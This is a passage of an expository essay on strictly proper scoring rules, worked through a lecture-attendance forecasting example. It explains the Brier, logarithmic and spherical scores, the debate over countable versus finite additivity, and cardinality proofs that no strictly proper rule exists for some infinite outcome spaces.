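# When no scoring rule can reward honest probability reports: infinite, continuous and open-ended outcomes

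## Scoring rules, honest reports and infinite sets of outcomes

A scoring rule is a formula for giving a probability forecast a numerical score once the outcome is known. Weather services use scoring rules to compare forecasters, economists use them to pay people for stating their beliefs, and machine-learning researchers minimise them to train models that output probabilities. The most useful rules are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probabilities she actually holds. Such rules are easy to find for questions with a short list of possible answers, and forecasters have used them since 1950. When the set of possible answers is infinite, a strictly proper rule may cover only some beliefs, or may not exist at all. Part of the reason is a dispute about the axioms of probability that began around 1930.

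### Paying for an honest forecast

Suppose the organiser of a public lecture wants to know how many people will come, and hires a forecaster who knows the speaker's following. Running out of chairs would be worse than putting out too many, so he asks her for a probability for each possible attendance instead of a single best guess. A flat fee would give her no reason to report those probabilities honestly. A bonus for naming the exact attendance would get him only a single number, with no indication of how unsure she is.

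The computer scientist John McCarthy worked on the same problem in 1956, with a weatherman instead of the lecture forecaster. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that the first task was to pay the weatherman so that he would "tell you his actual subjective probabilities", and that this puts a definite requirement on the payment formula.

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, a review by Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), defines the terms for that requirement. The *outcome space* is the set of all possible outcomes, which for the lecture is the whole numbers from 0 upwards. An *event* is a set of outcomes to which a report may assign a probability, such as "more than 200 people come". A *scoring rule* gives a penalty for each pair of report and outcome, so lower is better, and the organiser can set the pay at a fixed fee minus the penalty.

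The *expected penalty* of a report is the average of its possible penalties, each weighted by the forecaster's own probability for the outcome that would trigger it. A scoring rule is *proper* if no report has a lower expected penalty than the honest one, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a higher expected penalty. The *regret* of a report, which Waghmare and Ziegel call the divergence, is its expected penalty minus that of the honest report.

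A rule that is proper but not strictly proper may give forecasters little reason to be honest. The flat fee is proper because every report earns the same, so no report beats the honest one. Whether a rule is proper or strictly proper also depends on the class of beliefs being considered. A rule can be strictly proper for forecasters whose beliefs have some mathematical feature but not for anyone else.

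### The quadratic score on a yes/no event

A simpler question first. The hall seats 200; will it fill up? Let p be the forecaster's probability that it will, and q the probability she reports. The quadratic score, usually called the Brier score, sets the penalty at (1 − q)² if the hall fills and q² if it does not. Her expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

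The term p(1 − p) does not contain q, so her report does not affect it. The other term, (p − q)², is the regret. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the rule is strictly proper for yes/no events.

If p = 0.7, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 0.9, the expected penalty rises to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. The regret is 0.04, the square of the 0.2 difference between her report and p. If her fee is $100 minus $100 times the penalty, she expects $79 for reporting honestly and $75 for exaggerating.

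Forecasters have wondered why the formula needs squares. *Why the Brier Score is a "proper" scoring system* (1986), a note for US weather forecasters, starts from exactly that question: "Why square anything?" The answer appears as soon as one takes the squares away. Let the penalty be the plain gap, 1 − q if the hall fills and q if it does not. The expected penalty becomes

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q,

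a straight line in q, and a sloping straight line has its lowest point at one end. With p = 0.7 the honest report costs 0.42 on average, a report of 0.9 costs 0.34, and a report of 1 costs 0.30. A forecaster who thinks the hall slightly more likely than not to fill, at 0.51, does best to say 1, and so does one who is at 0.99. The organiser cannot tell them apart. The online chapter *Scoring Rules* describes the quadratic term as a punishment added to the naive linear score to stop forecasters from pushing their reports all the way to 0 or 1.

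A picture explains why the squares work, and shows how to find other rules. Plot the expected penalty of honest reporting against p. For the quadratic score this gives the arch p(1 − p), which is zero at both ends and highest in the middle. Now fix one report q and plot its expected penalty as p varies. The result is a straight line, and it touches the arch at p = q and lies above it everywhere else. The vertical gap between line and arch is the regret. Any arch that curves downwards throughout, with no flat stretches, yields a strictly proper rule in the same way: to grade the report q, use the tangent line at q and read off its heights at p = 1 and p = 0 as the penalties for yes and no. (At the very ends a tangent can be infinitely steep, and the penalty there infinite.)

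This assumes that the forecaster cares only about her expected pay. At p = 0.7, an honest report pays her $91 if the hall fills and $51 if it does not, or $79 on average. A report of 0.5 pays $75 either way, and a cautious person may well prefer that certainty. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* therefore argues that we must know how an agent responds to uncertainty before a proper rule can elicit the agent's belief. If the organiser knows her utility for money, he can adjust the payments to cancel its effect. He can also pay her in lottery tickets, so that her score sets her chance of winning one fixed prize. She wants that chance to be as high as possible, whatever the prize is worth to her. *Dual Scoring* traces this method to the statistician Leonard Savage.

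### Three scores for a finite list of outcomes

The organiser might divide attendance into bands, say under 50, 50 to 99, 100 to 199, and 200 or more. The forecaster holds beliefs p₁, …, pₙ and reports probabilities q₁, …, qₙ that add up to 1. Three strictly proper scores appear most often in the literature. In the table, yᵢ equals 1 for the outcome that happens and 0 for the others, and the last two columns give the regret for a yes/no event that the forecaster believes is 70% likely.

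| Score | Penalty when outcome j happens | Regret | Report of 0.9 | Report of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −ln qⱼ | Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) | 0.154 | infinite |
| Quadratic | Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ)² | Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² | 0.080 | 0.180 |
| Spherical | 1 − qⱼ / √(Σ qᵢ²) | √(Σ pᵢ²) − Σ pᵢqᵢ / √(Σ qᵢ²) | 0.033 | 0.062 |

The quadratic figures are twice those of the yes/no formula because the sum counts the "yes" gap and the "no" gap separately. Multiplying a penalty by a positive constant does not change which report is best, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

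The quadratic score is strict because its regret is a sum of squares that is zero only when the report matches the belief. The logarithmic score is strict because ln x is less than x − 1 unless x = 1. The spherical score treats the report and the belief as vectors, and its regret depends on the angle between them. It is strict because the entries of each list add up to 1, so two different lists can't point in the same direction.

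The scores penalize confident mistakes differently. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives probability zero to an outcome that then happens receives an infinite penalty. The difference is also large for small nonzero probabilities. If an event happens, having lowered its probability from 1% to 0.1% adds 2.3 to the logarithmic penalty and about 0.04 to the quadratic one. The logarithmic score also uses only the probability of the outcome that happened, while the other two need the probabilities of all outcomes.

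These rules came from several fields. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters could improve their grades by "hedging" or "playing the system", and Brier (1950) proposed the quadratic score as a remedy in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He argued from frequencies. In his example it rained on 3 of 10 occasions, and a forecaster who must give the same probability every time gets the lowest (best) average score, 0.42, by saying 0.3. Saying 0.2 every time scores 0.44, and the difference of 0.02 is twice the square of 0.1, as the regret formula requires. The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the logarithmic score in 1952. McCarthy was, by Waghmare and Ziegel's account, the first to state propriety clearly in its present form, and his 1956 paper also characterised the proper rules for finite outcome spaces using the arch and its tangents.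 In 1971 Savage built a theory of subjective probability on such rules, and the same year Hendrickson and Buehler (1971) extended McCarthy's characterisation to probability densities in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*.

### A fair lottery on the whole numbers

The organiser's original question had no bands, so attendance could be 0, 1, 2 and so on. The obvious solution is to make the lists in the table infinitely long. Whether that is enough depends on which beliefs about infinitely many outcomes are allowed, and probability theorists disagree about this.

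Under *finite additivity*, which is generally accepted, the probability of a union of finitely many disjoint events is the sum of their probabilities. *Countable additivity* extends this to infinite sequences of disjoint events. Ordinary beliefs about attendance satisfy both. So do the probabilities in a lottery where someone flips a fair coin until it first lands heads and announces the number of flips. The number n has probability 1/2ⁿ, and ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … adds up to 1.

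In a lottery with one ticket for every whole number from 1 up and no ticket favoured, each ticket must have the same probability. If that probability were positive, however small, enough tickets together would have a probability above 1, so it must be 0. The tickets' probabilities then add up to 0, but the probability that some ticket wins is 1, so countable additivity fails. A belief like this, which is finitely but not countably additive, is called *merely finitely additive*.

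Such a belief is strange but not contradictory. Regazzini (2012), in *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity*, constructs one from fair draws from the numbers 1 to n. As n grows, the probability of drawing an even number tends to ½, a multiple of ten to 1/10, and any single number to 0. For some sets the probability never settles. The share of numbers whose first digit is 1, for instance, keeps swinging between about 1/9 and 5/9. A theorem of the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti guarantees that one can still assign probabilities to all these sets without breaking finite additivity, though there are many ways to do it.

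A countably additive belief about whole numbers is fixed completely by the probabilities of the individual numbers, because the probability of any set is the sum of its members' probabilities. Merely finitely additive beliefs are not fixed in this way. For example, a fair draw from all the whole numbers and a fair draw from only the even numbers both give every individual number a probability of 0, but the probability of drawing an even number is ½ in the first case and 1 in the second. A scoring rule that uses only the probabilities of individual numbers cannot distinguish these two beliefs, so the forecaster would also have to report probabilities for sets of numbers.

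### Should a rational belief be countably additive?

De Finetti came to reject countable additivity as a general requirement in the second half of 1929, according to Regazzini, and defended the rejection in 1930 in an exchange with the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. He held that the properties of probability have to be proved from an account of what probability is, not simply decreed. On his account, a person's probabilities are the prices at which she would buy or sell bets, and they are *coherent* if no finite collection of such bets guarantees her a loss. Coherence implies finite additivity but not countable additivity. *Beyond finite additivity* (Howson 2024) reports that de Finetti also proved that prices are coherent exactly when no alternative set of numbers would get a lower Brier penalty in every case, and that he came to prefer this second test because strategic considerations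 can distort betting.

De Finetti's best argument is about neutrality. A person is allowed to believe that a draw from a finite list is fair, or to hold a uniform density over an interval, even though every point in the interval then has probability 0. He argued that a fair draw from a countably infinite list, the case in between, should be allowed too. Under countable additivity, a person with no information about the winning ticket must place nearly all her probability on some finite set of tickets, and he found it strange that "a formal axiom, instead of being neutral" should dictate an opinion of that sort.

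Opponents point out that someone who prices every ticket at zero can be made to lose money for certain. She gives away a one-dollar claim on each ticket, one ticket wins, and she owes a dollar. De Finetti replied that this takes infinitely many bets, and that a person who finds each bet fair need not find the infinite bundle fair. Kenny Easwaran strengthens the objection in *Why Countable Additivity?* by making each bet seem favourable to her. Suppose she sells the claim on ticket n for 1/3ⁿ dollars. She thinks each claim is worthless, so she expects to profit on every sale. But she takes in only 50 cents in total and is certain to pay out a dollar. The argument does not extend to an uncountable set of tickets, because uncountably many positive payments add up to an infinite sum in her favour. So Easwaran has an answer to the complaint that it is arbitrary to demand additivity for countable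 collections but not for larger ones. The bundle is still infinite, though, so anyone who accepted de Finetti's reply to the original objection can repeat it here.

Easwaran's other argument is the better of the two and involves no bets. Ticket n wins with probability 0 in the fair lottery and 1/2ⁿ in the coin-flip lottery, so every ticket-holder would be better off in the coin-flip lottery, although both lotteries have the same tickets and exactly one winner. A defender of de Finetti has to accept that a change of lottery can improve everybody's chances at once, which is a consistent position but an uncomfortable one. In finite lotteries this is provably impossible, because the improved chances would add up to more than 1. The defender may reply that extending this result to infinite lotteries assumes the point at issue.

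Learning causes further trouble, as in an example that the mathematician Lester Dubins put to de Finetti and Howson retells. A hidden toss of a fair coin decides whether a number will come from the fair lottery or the coin-flip lottery. Suppose you then see the number 12. The fair lottery had probability 0 of producing it and the coin-flip lottery 1/4096, so by Bayes's theorem you become certain that it came from the coin-flip lottery. The same happens with every other number. You therefore know in advance that you will become certain of the coin-flip lottery, yet you now give it probability one half. De Finetti thought results like this "paradoxical only until we become accustomed to them". Howson considers that reply disingenuous and proposes a rule that blocks the example: if each statement in a countable list has probability 1, so does their conjunction. The rule also excludes the fair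 lottery, where "ticket 1 loses", "ticket 2 loses" and so on all have probability 1 but cannot all be true. The rule is weaker than countable additivity, and Howson leaves open whether to adopt the full axiom.

Some authors try to keep the lottery fair by giving each ticket an infinitely small positive probability in an extended number system. *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes* (2025) argues that such models don't reject countable additivity, because they have their own counterpart of it. The comparison of lotteries still applies to these models, because an infinitely small number is smaller than 1/2ⁿ for every n.

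Most mathematicians assume countable additivity because so many theorems depend on it. Regazzini reports de Finetti's example of what can go wrong without it. A coin has probability p of heads, but the fair lottery picks a moment after which it always lands tails. Every finite run of tosses still has its usual probability, because the chosen moment falls after any given toss with probability 1. Yet the long-run frequency of heads tends to 0 rather than p, also with probability 1. Andrei Kolmogorov, who made countable additivity central to the modern theory in 1933, defended it only as expedient. *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2026) notes that he thought it "almost impossible to elucidate" what the axiom means empirically.

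Someone designing a scoring rule doesn't have to settle the dispute, but does have to decide which beliefs the rule should work for. Under merely finitely additive beliefs, one report can do worse than another at every outcome and still tie with it in expectation. Suppose one report receives a penalty of 1/n when the number n comes up, and another is never penalized. A believer in the fair lottery is certain that the number will exceed a thousand, so her expected penalty for the first report is below 1/1000. She is equally certain that it will exceed a million, and so on, so the expected penalty can only be 0, the same as for the second report. A strictly proper rule must prevent any other report from tying with the honest one in expectation, and on some outcome spaces no rule does this for all finitely additive beliefs.

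### Three meanings of "unbounded"

People describe a question as open-ended or unbounded for different reasons, and each brings its own difficulty for scoring.

Even a short interval can contain infinitely many outcomes. For example, a lecture could end at any of infinitely many moments between eight and nine o'clock. The difficulties are deciding which sets of moments count as events, which beliefs are admissible, and whether any strictly proper rule covers all of those beliefs.

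The quantity may also have no upper limit, as with attendance if the organiser can always find a bigger field. Suppose a forecaster gives probability ½ to an attendance of 2, ¼ to 4, ⅛ to 8, and so on. Her probabilities are countably additive and add up to 1, but each term contributes 1 to her expected attendance, which is therefore infinite. A rule that measures distances between forecast and outcome can fail for such a belief. For this reason Waghmare and Ziegel restrict the continuous ranked probability score, the standard rule for real-valued quantities, to beliefs with a finite mean.

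In other cases nobody has listed the possible answers, as when a forecaster must predict the first question from the audience. If the organiser cuts questions off at 500 characters, the outcome space is finite, and every formula in the table applies in principle. But two problems remain that more mathematics about infinite sets would not solve. No forecaster can write out all the probabilities, and any list she does write will probably omit the question that is asked. Somebody must also decide whether "Who paid for this study?" and "Who funded the research?" are the same outcome.

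The difficulties can occur together or apart. Attendance in a hall with 200 seats and no standing room has none of them.

### Eliciting a belief and fitting a model

So far the scoring rule has served to pay someone who already holds a belief. Statisticians also use the same formulas where nobody holds a belief at all. Suppose the organiser has no forecaster, only records of ten past lectures, seven of which filled the hall. He wants a number q to use as the probability for the next one, and picks the q that would have had the lowest average quadratic penalty on the records:

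[7(1 − q)² + 3q²] / 10 = 0.21 + (0.7 − q)².

The minimum is at q = 0.7. The algebra is the same as before, with the observed frequency in place of the forecaster's belief. Brier made this kind of argument about rain in 1950. The linear score fails here too, because it would lead the organiser to choose q = 1 and conclude that the hall always fills.

Waghmare and Ziegel describe the general method, which is to compute the average penalty on the data for each model in a family with adjustable parameters, and keep the parameters with the smallest average. With the logarithmic score this is maximum likelihood, the most widely used way of estimating a distribution. If the family contains the distribution that produced the data, strict propriety guarantees that only that distribution has the lowest expected penalty. If the family does not contain it, different strictly proper scores may pick different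 models, and they may rank two flawed forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

One rule can therefore serve both elicitation and fitting, but the expectation is taken under the agent's own probabilities in elicitation and under the process that generates the data in fitting. A forecaster who sincerely believes that a hall has a 0.7 probability of filling, when such halls fill only one time in five, will average a penalty of 0.41, compared with 0.16 for someone who reports 0.2. Her report is still honest, and given her beliefs, no other report had a lower expected penalty. A low average penalty is evidence of accuracy, but calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, needs a separate test.

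The dispute over countable additivity matters less for fitting models than for rewarding honest reports. The distribution that gives each of N observations probability 1/N is always countably additive, and so are the distributions in the model families that statisticians fit. Someone fitting a model can therefore usually ignore the fair lottery, but a rule that is meant to reward every coherent believer for honesty has to work for the lottery too.

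## Checking whether a strictly proper rule exists

A scoring rule that rewards believers in the fair lottery for honesty must score the probabilities they report for sets of tickets. Whether such a rule exists depends on which events the designer requires the report to cover and which beliefs the designer allows the forecaster to hold. These questions did not arise for the four attendance bands, because four bands have only sixteen sets, and finite and countable additivity are the same requirement in a finite outcome space.

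A scoring rule gives each report a *penalty function*, which assigns a penalty to every outcome. If reports of two different beliefs have the same penalty function, a forecaster who holds one belief can report the other and receive the same penalty whatever happens, so the rule is not strictly proper. A strictly proper rule therefore needs at least as many penalty functions as there are beliefs, a necessary condition that is easy to check.

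One infinite set has as many members as another if their members can be paired off one to one. Here N is the number of outcomes, finite or infinite, and 2^N is the number of sets of outcomes. Georg Cantor proved that 2^N is larger than N even when N is infinite. The symbol ω stands for the number of whole numbers, and 2^ω is the number of real numbers, called the continuum.

### Every set of outcomes, every finitely additive belief

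In the most demanding design, the forecaster reports a probability for every set of outcomes and may hold any finitely additive belief. Michael Nielsen, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, showed that no scoring rule can be strictly proper for this design when the outcome space is infinite, but his proof relied on extra assumptions about the rule. In 2021 the philosopher Alexander Pruss proved the same result without those assumptions, using little more than a counting argument.

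The proof concerns forecasters who give every event probability 0 or 1. The events to which such a forecaster gives probability 1 form an *ultrafilter*. Because the probabilities are finitely additive, the ultrafilter contains exactly one of each event and its complement, and it contains the overlap of any two of its events. Some of these forecasters are certain of a single outcome. For example, a person who is sure that the number 12 will come up gives probability 1 to every set that contains 12 and 0 to the rest. Others give each single number probability 0, as the fair lottery does. But the fair lottery gives the even numbers probability ½, while these forecasters give every set probability 0 or 1, so they are certain either that the number will be even or that it will be odd.

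An ultrafilter belief assigns every event a probability of 0 or 1. So if two forecasters hold different ultrafilter beliefs, there is at least one event that one of them is certain will happen and the other is certain won't.

There are 2^(2^N) ultrafilter beliefs on an infinite space with N outcomes. For a countable space, we can show this with polynomials. Let the outcomes be all polynomials with rational coefficients, which we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each real number r, consider the event that the polynomial is positive at r. Given finitely many real numbers, some polynomial on the list is positive at any we choose and negative at the rest, so finitely many opinions about different events never contradict each other. So for any set X of real numbers, some ultrafilter belief assigns probability 1 to a positive value at every r in X and to a zero or negative value at every other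 r. Different sets X give different beliefs, and there are 2^(2^ω) sets of real numbers.

Penalty functions are much scarcer. A penalty is a real number or infinite, which leaves 2^ω possible values, and a penalty function picks one value for each outcome. That makes

(2^ω)^N = 2^(ω × N) = 2^N

penalty functions, because multiplying an infinite N by ω doesn't make it any larger. On the whole numbers, a penalty function is an infinite list of real numbers, and by interleaving their digits one can pack the whole list into a single real number.

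There are 2^(2^N) ultrafilter beliefs but only 2^N penalty functions, which is a smaller number by Cantor's theorem, so two different beliefs must share a penalty function. The rule then gives the same penalty, whatever happens, to a forecaster who is certain of some event and to another who is certain of its opposite. Each therefore expects the same penalty from the other's report as from her own.

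The argument holds whether or not the rule is proper and whether or not the penalty varies continuously with the report. It does require the Axiom of Choice, the principle that one can pick a member from each of infinitely many sets at once without specifying how. Pruss points out that without the axiom, the only ultrafilter beliefs might be the ordinary ones. There are only N of those, too few for the counting argument to work. Because the proof relies on the axiom, it also gives no example of two beliefs that a particular rule fails to distinguish.

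Excluding forecasters who are certain about everything changes very little. Averaging any ultrafilter belief equally with the coin-flip lottery gives an undogmatic belief, which assigns a probability strictly between 0 and 1 to every event except the impossible one and the certain one. There are as many of these averages as there are ultrafilter beliefs, so two of the averages must also have the same penalty function, even though they differ by ½ on some event.

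Nielsen (2022), in *Accuracy and Probabilism in Infinite Domains*, adopts the counting proof and concludes that insisting on strict propriety in infinite domains is "a non-starter". Pruss thinks the lesson could be either that we should be more suspicious of arguments that rely on strict propriety, including those about finite cases, or that we should require countable additivity when the outcome space is infinite. A designer can also keep strict propriety without excluding any finitely additive beliefs by having the forecaster report on fewer events.

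### A countable list of events

Suppose the organiser of the lecture wants probabilities only for events on a countable list. The list should be an *algebra*, meaning it contains the complement of every event on it and the union of any two. One example is the collection of all sets of whole numbers that repeat with some fixed period from some point onwards. It includes "an even number", "a multiple of ten", "exactly 12" and "more than 200". The fair lottery gives each set in this algebra a probability equal to its long-run share of the whole numbers.

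Call the events A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on. The report q gives a probability to each, and yₙ is 1 if Aₙ happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *weighted Brier sum* is the penalty

S = Σ 2⁻ⁿ (q(Aₙ) − yₙ)².

It applies the Brier score to every event on the list, with weight ½ for A₁, ¼ for A₂, ⅛ for A₃ and so on. The weights add up to 1, so the total penalty lies between 0 and 1.

To find the expected penalty, one would like to take the expectation of each term and add up the results. With merely finitely additive beliefs this step can fail. In the fair lottery, let the nth term be 1 if ticket n wins and 0 otherwise. Each term has expectation 0, but exactly one ticket wins, so the sum of the terms is always 1. The weights prevent this failure. Cut the penalty after its first m terms. Finite additivity is enough to take the expectation of those m terms one at a time. The remaining terms together never exceed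 2⁻ᵐ, whatever the outcome, so their expectation cannot exceed 2⁻ᵐ either, and it shrinks to nothing as m grows. (In the lottery example, the terms after the mth still add up to 1 for every ticket beyond m.) By the algebra for a single yes/no event, a forecaster with belief p therefore has the expected penalty

Σ 2⁻ⁿ p(Aₙ)(1 − p(Aₙ)) + Σ 2⁻ⁿ (p(Aₙ) − q(Aₙ))².

Her report affects only the second sum, the regret. The regret is zero only if q matches p on every event on the list, so the rule is strictly proper for all finitely additive beliefs about these events. The formula also holds for reports that break the probability axioms, and these also have positive regret.

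This rule distinguishes between a fair draw from all the whole numbers and a fair draw from only the even ones. If "even" is the first event on the list, a forecaster who believes in one of these draws and reports the other has a regret of at least ½ × (½)² = 1/8.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating countably many forecasts*, prove that a sum of countably many strictly proper scores can stay strictly proper under merely finitely additive beliefs. This holds if the expected total error and the expected total penalty are finite and the penalties do not rise too sharply over short ranges.

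One of their examples bears on the old complaint that a believer in the fair lottery loses money for certain. She reports 0 for every ticket and receives an unweighted quadratic penalty for each. Exactly one ticket wins, so her total penalty is always 1. Suppose a rival reports qᵢ for each ticket i, with at least one qᵢ above 0. When ticket i wins, the rival's total is 1 − 2qᵢ plus the sum of all the squared reports. If that sum is infinite, the rival does worse at every outcome. If it is finite, the qᵢ must shrink towards 0, so the rival's total is above 1 for all but finitely many winning tickets. No rival set of forecasts therefore does better than hers at every outcome, so she faces no equivalent of the sure betting loss under this penalty.

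The conditions matter because adding up infinitely many strictly proper rules can produce a rule that gives honest forecasts a larger penalty than dishonest ones at every outcome. In another example from Schervish and colleagues, the forecaster predicts an infinite sequence of quantities, and the penalty for each quantity is steeper than for the one before. Each penalty is strictly proper by itself, but the total is always above 3 for the honest forecasts and always below 1.5 if the forecaster halves every one of them.

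The counting proof therefore depends as much on the number of events as on finite additivity. Nielsen's conclusion is correct when every set of outcomes is an event, as in that paper, but it does not extend to every infinite outcome space. If there are only countably many events, a belief is a list of countably many numbers, so there are at most 2^ω beliefs and no shortage of penalty functions.

Adding more terms can't produce a strictly proper rule for the larger family. Uncountably many positive weights always have an infinite sum, so any weighting with a finite total gives weight zero to all but countably many events. If a forecaster's beliefs are merely finitely additive, the probabilities of the scored events don't determine those of the unscored ones. The numbers whose first digit is 1, for instance, never settle into a repeating pattern, so a rule for the periodic family doesn't score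 the forecaster's report about that set unless the designer adds it. The designer can add any countable collection of sets, and a language has only countably many finite sentences, so in principle the rule could cover every event that can be described in that language. But the designer can't close the periodic family under countable unions. The family contains every single-number set, so its countable unions include all sets of whole numbers, and the counting proof applies again.

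### Countably additive beliefs

If the organiser accepts only countably additive beliefs, a countable list of graded events can settle the probabilities of uncountably many others. The whole numbers are the simplest example, because the probabilities of single numbers already fix the whole belief. Pruss (2021), in *More dwindling of the prospects for an accuracy-based argument for probabilism*, uses the spherical score here. In penalty form, a report q receives

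1 − q(n) / √(Σ q(i)²)

when the number n comes up. The sum under the root is finite because the squares of probabilities are no larger than the probabilities themselves, which add up to 1. The penalty always lies between 0 and 1, and it varies continuously with the report. For the coin-flip lottery the root is about 0.577, so an honest report has a penalty of 0.134 if the number is 1 and 0.567 if it is 2. The expected penalty is 0.423.

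The rule is strictly proper for the same reason as on a finite list, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that Σ p(i)q(i) is at most √(Σ p(i)²) × √(Σ q(i)²), with equality only if the two lists are proportional. Pruss extends the rule to reports that break the probability axioms by giving them all the same penalties, which in penalty form are 1 − 1/(2n) when the outcome is n. By the same inequality, every forecaster whose probabilities are countably additive expects a larger penalty from such a report than from an honest one. The extension is rather crude, since a report that barely breaks the axioms gets the same penalties as one that breaks them badly.

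For the fair lottery the formula would divide 0 by 0, so the rule needs the restriction to countably additive beliefs.

A more general construction works for every *countably generated* family of events, meaning one that a designer can build from a countable list of events by taking complements and countable unions. She first adds complements and finite unions to the list until nothing new appears. This gives an algebra that is still countable, and she applies the weighted Brier sum to it.

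The list has to be completed because two beliefs can agree on all the starting events and still differ. Suppose the four attendance bands are under 50, 50 to 99, 100 to 199, and 200 or more, and the starting events are "under 100" and "50 to 199". One forecaster gives each band probability ¼. Another splits her probability equally between "50 to 99" and "200 or more". Both give each starting event probability ½, but the first gives their overlap, "50 to 99", probability ¼ and the second gives it ½. A rule that grades only the two starting events scores both forecasters the same.

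If two countably additive beliefs agree on the whole algebra, however, they agree on every event in the larger family. The collection of events on which they agree contains the union of any increasing sequence of its members, because under countable additivity the probability of the union is the limit of the probabilities along the sequence. It likewise contains the intersection of any decreasing sequence. By the monotone class theorem, a collection that contains an algebra and is closed under such limits contains everything one can build from the algebra by complements and countable unions, which here is the whole family. Two different beliefs must therefore differ somewhere on the algebra, so the regret is positive.

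The step to the limit fails for the fair lottery over the positive integers, because the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on each have probability 0 but their union has probability 1.

The rule is also continuous. If two reports differ by at most 0.01 on every event, their penalties differ by at most 0.02 at every outcome.

Most outcome spaces that forecasters meet in practice fall into this category. For the whole numbers, the sets containing a single number generate every set. For real numbers, such as the exact time at which the lecture ends, the events "it ends by time r" with r rational generate all intervals and the other sets to which probability theory normally assigns probabilities. Finite texts over a finite alphabet, such as the first question from the audience, form a countable set even with no limit on their length. They can be listed by length, and alphabetically within each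 length, and then treated like whole numbers. The set of infinite texts is uncountable, but the countably many events "the text begins with these letters" generate the usual family of sets.

Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston (2010), in *Proper scoring rules with arbitrary value functions*, use a related method to cover a similarly wide class of outcome spaces, the complete separable metric spaces. These spaces have a notion of distance and no missing limit points, and some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point. The class includes the real numbers, finite lists of real numbers, and continuous curves over a time interval. Instead of events, they use a countable list of continuous functions of the outcome, with values between −1 and 1, whose expectations together determine the belief. Their penalty is the weighted sum of squared gaps between the functions' expected and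 actual values, apart from a constant factor and a term that doesn't depend on the report. They also note that summing over only finitely many of the functions gives a rule that is proper but not strictly proper.

A strictly proper rule can still give a forecaster no practical reason to report some probabilities honestly. The 30th event on the list has a weight of about one in a billion. Suppose the organiser pays $100 minus $100 times the penalty, and a forecaster who thinks that event is 10% likely reports 90%. The event's own term then lowers her expected payment by only about six millionths of a cent. The order of the list determines which errors are expensive, and the right order can't be determined by mathematics alone.

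### A yes/no answer for every moment

Countable additivity does not guarantee a strictly proper rule when the family of events has no countable list of generators. Suppose the organiser wants a forecast of the coughing during the lecture. Each outcome records, for every moment between eight and nine o'clock, whether someone in the hall is coughing, and any pattern is possible. An hour has 2^ω moments, so each record contains 2^ω yes/no answers. In general, if a record contains κ yes/no answers, the set of all such records, written {0,1}^κ, has 2^κ members.

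The usual family of events for this space, the product family, starts from "someone is coughing at moment t" for each t and adds complements and countable unions. Every event in it depends on only countably many moments, because each starting event depends on one, a complement depends on the same moments as the original, and a countable union of such events still depends on only countably many. A complete record of the hour is not an event in this family, because it depends on every moment.

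The same limit applies to penalty functions. A forecaster can have an expected penalty only if she has a probability for "the penalty lies between a and b", so the set of outcomes where this holds must be an event. There are countably many such events with a and b rational, and together they determine the penalty, so the penalty function depends on countably many moments.

The count is now short. There are at most κ^ω ways to choose countably many of the κ moments, and each choice allows at most 2^ω penalty functions, which makes κ^ω in all. Now consider the forecasters who are certain of one particular record. Their beliefs are countably additive, and there are 2^κ of them, one for each record. If 2^κ is larger than κ^ω, two of these forecasters must share a penalty function, and no rule is strictly proper for all countably additive beliefs. When κ is the continuum,

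κ^ω = (2^ω)^ω = 2^(ω × ω) = 2^ω,

while 2^κ is 2^(2^ω), so there are too many beliefs. For a countable κ the two sides are equal and the proof doesn't apply, as one would expect, since the product family then has a countable list of generators. For an uncountable κ smaller than the continuum, if there is one, the standard axioms of set theory do not settle whether 2^κ exceeds κ^ω.

Pruss (2023) shows in *Strictly proper scoring rules in an infinite context* that allowing more penalty values than there are real numbers does not make a strictly proper rule possible here, as long as any two penalties can be ranked. Among so many forecasters, two must be certain of different records that agree at all of the countably many moments that affect either one's penalty. Each of their reports then receives the same penalty whichever of the two records occurs. If one report has the lower penalty, both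 forecasters prefer it, and if the penalties are equal, neither has a reason to prefer her own. The obstacle is the requirement that penalties have expectations, which applies however many penalty values are allowed.

Making single records into events doesn't help either. We can do so by adding to the family every set that differs from one of its members at only countably many records. Some forecasters are certain about half of the moments (a half that still contains κ of them) and treat the rest as independent fair coins. They give every countable set of records probability 0, so changing a penalty function at countably many records makes no difference to them. Ignoring such changes, there are again at most κ^ω penalty functions, but there are still 2^κ of these forecasters.

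This failure need not affect forecasts of temperatures or prices over time. The organiser who wants a forecast of the hall's temperature from eight to nine can assume that it changes continuously, so its values at rational times determine the whole curve. The countably many events "the temperature at time t is at most r", with t and r rational, then generate the whole family, and the weighted Brier sum applies. The impossibility affects forecasts of arbitrary patterns over uncountably many moments, where no assumption such as continuity links the values at different moments.

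### The general recipe and its limits

For a yes/no event, the tangents of any arch that curves downwards throughout give a strictly proper rule. A similar construction covers infinite outcome spaces. Let H(p) be the expected penalty for a forecaster who believes p and reports it honestly. For any fixed report, the expected penalty is linear in p, meaning that the average of two beliefs gives the average of their expected penalties. If the rule is proper, H is the minimum of these linear functions, so it is concave, which is the general form of curving downwards.

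The recipe also runs in the other direction. In place of a tangent line it uses a *supergradient* of H at the report q, which is a function h of the outcome such that

H(p) ≤ H(q) + E_p[h] − E_q[h]

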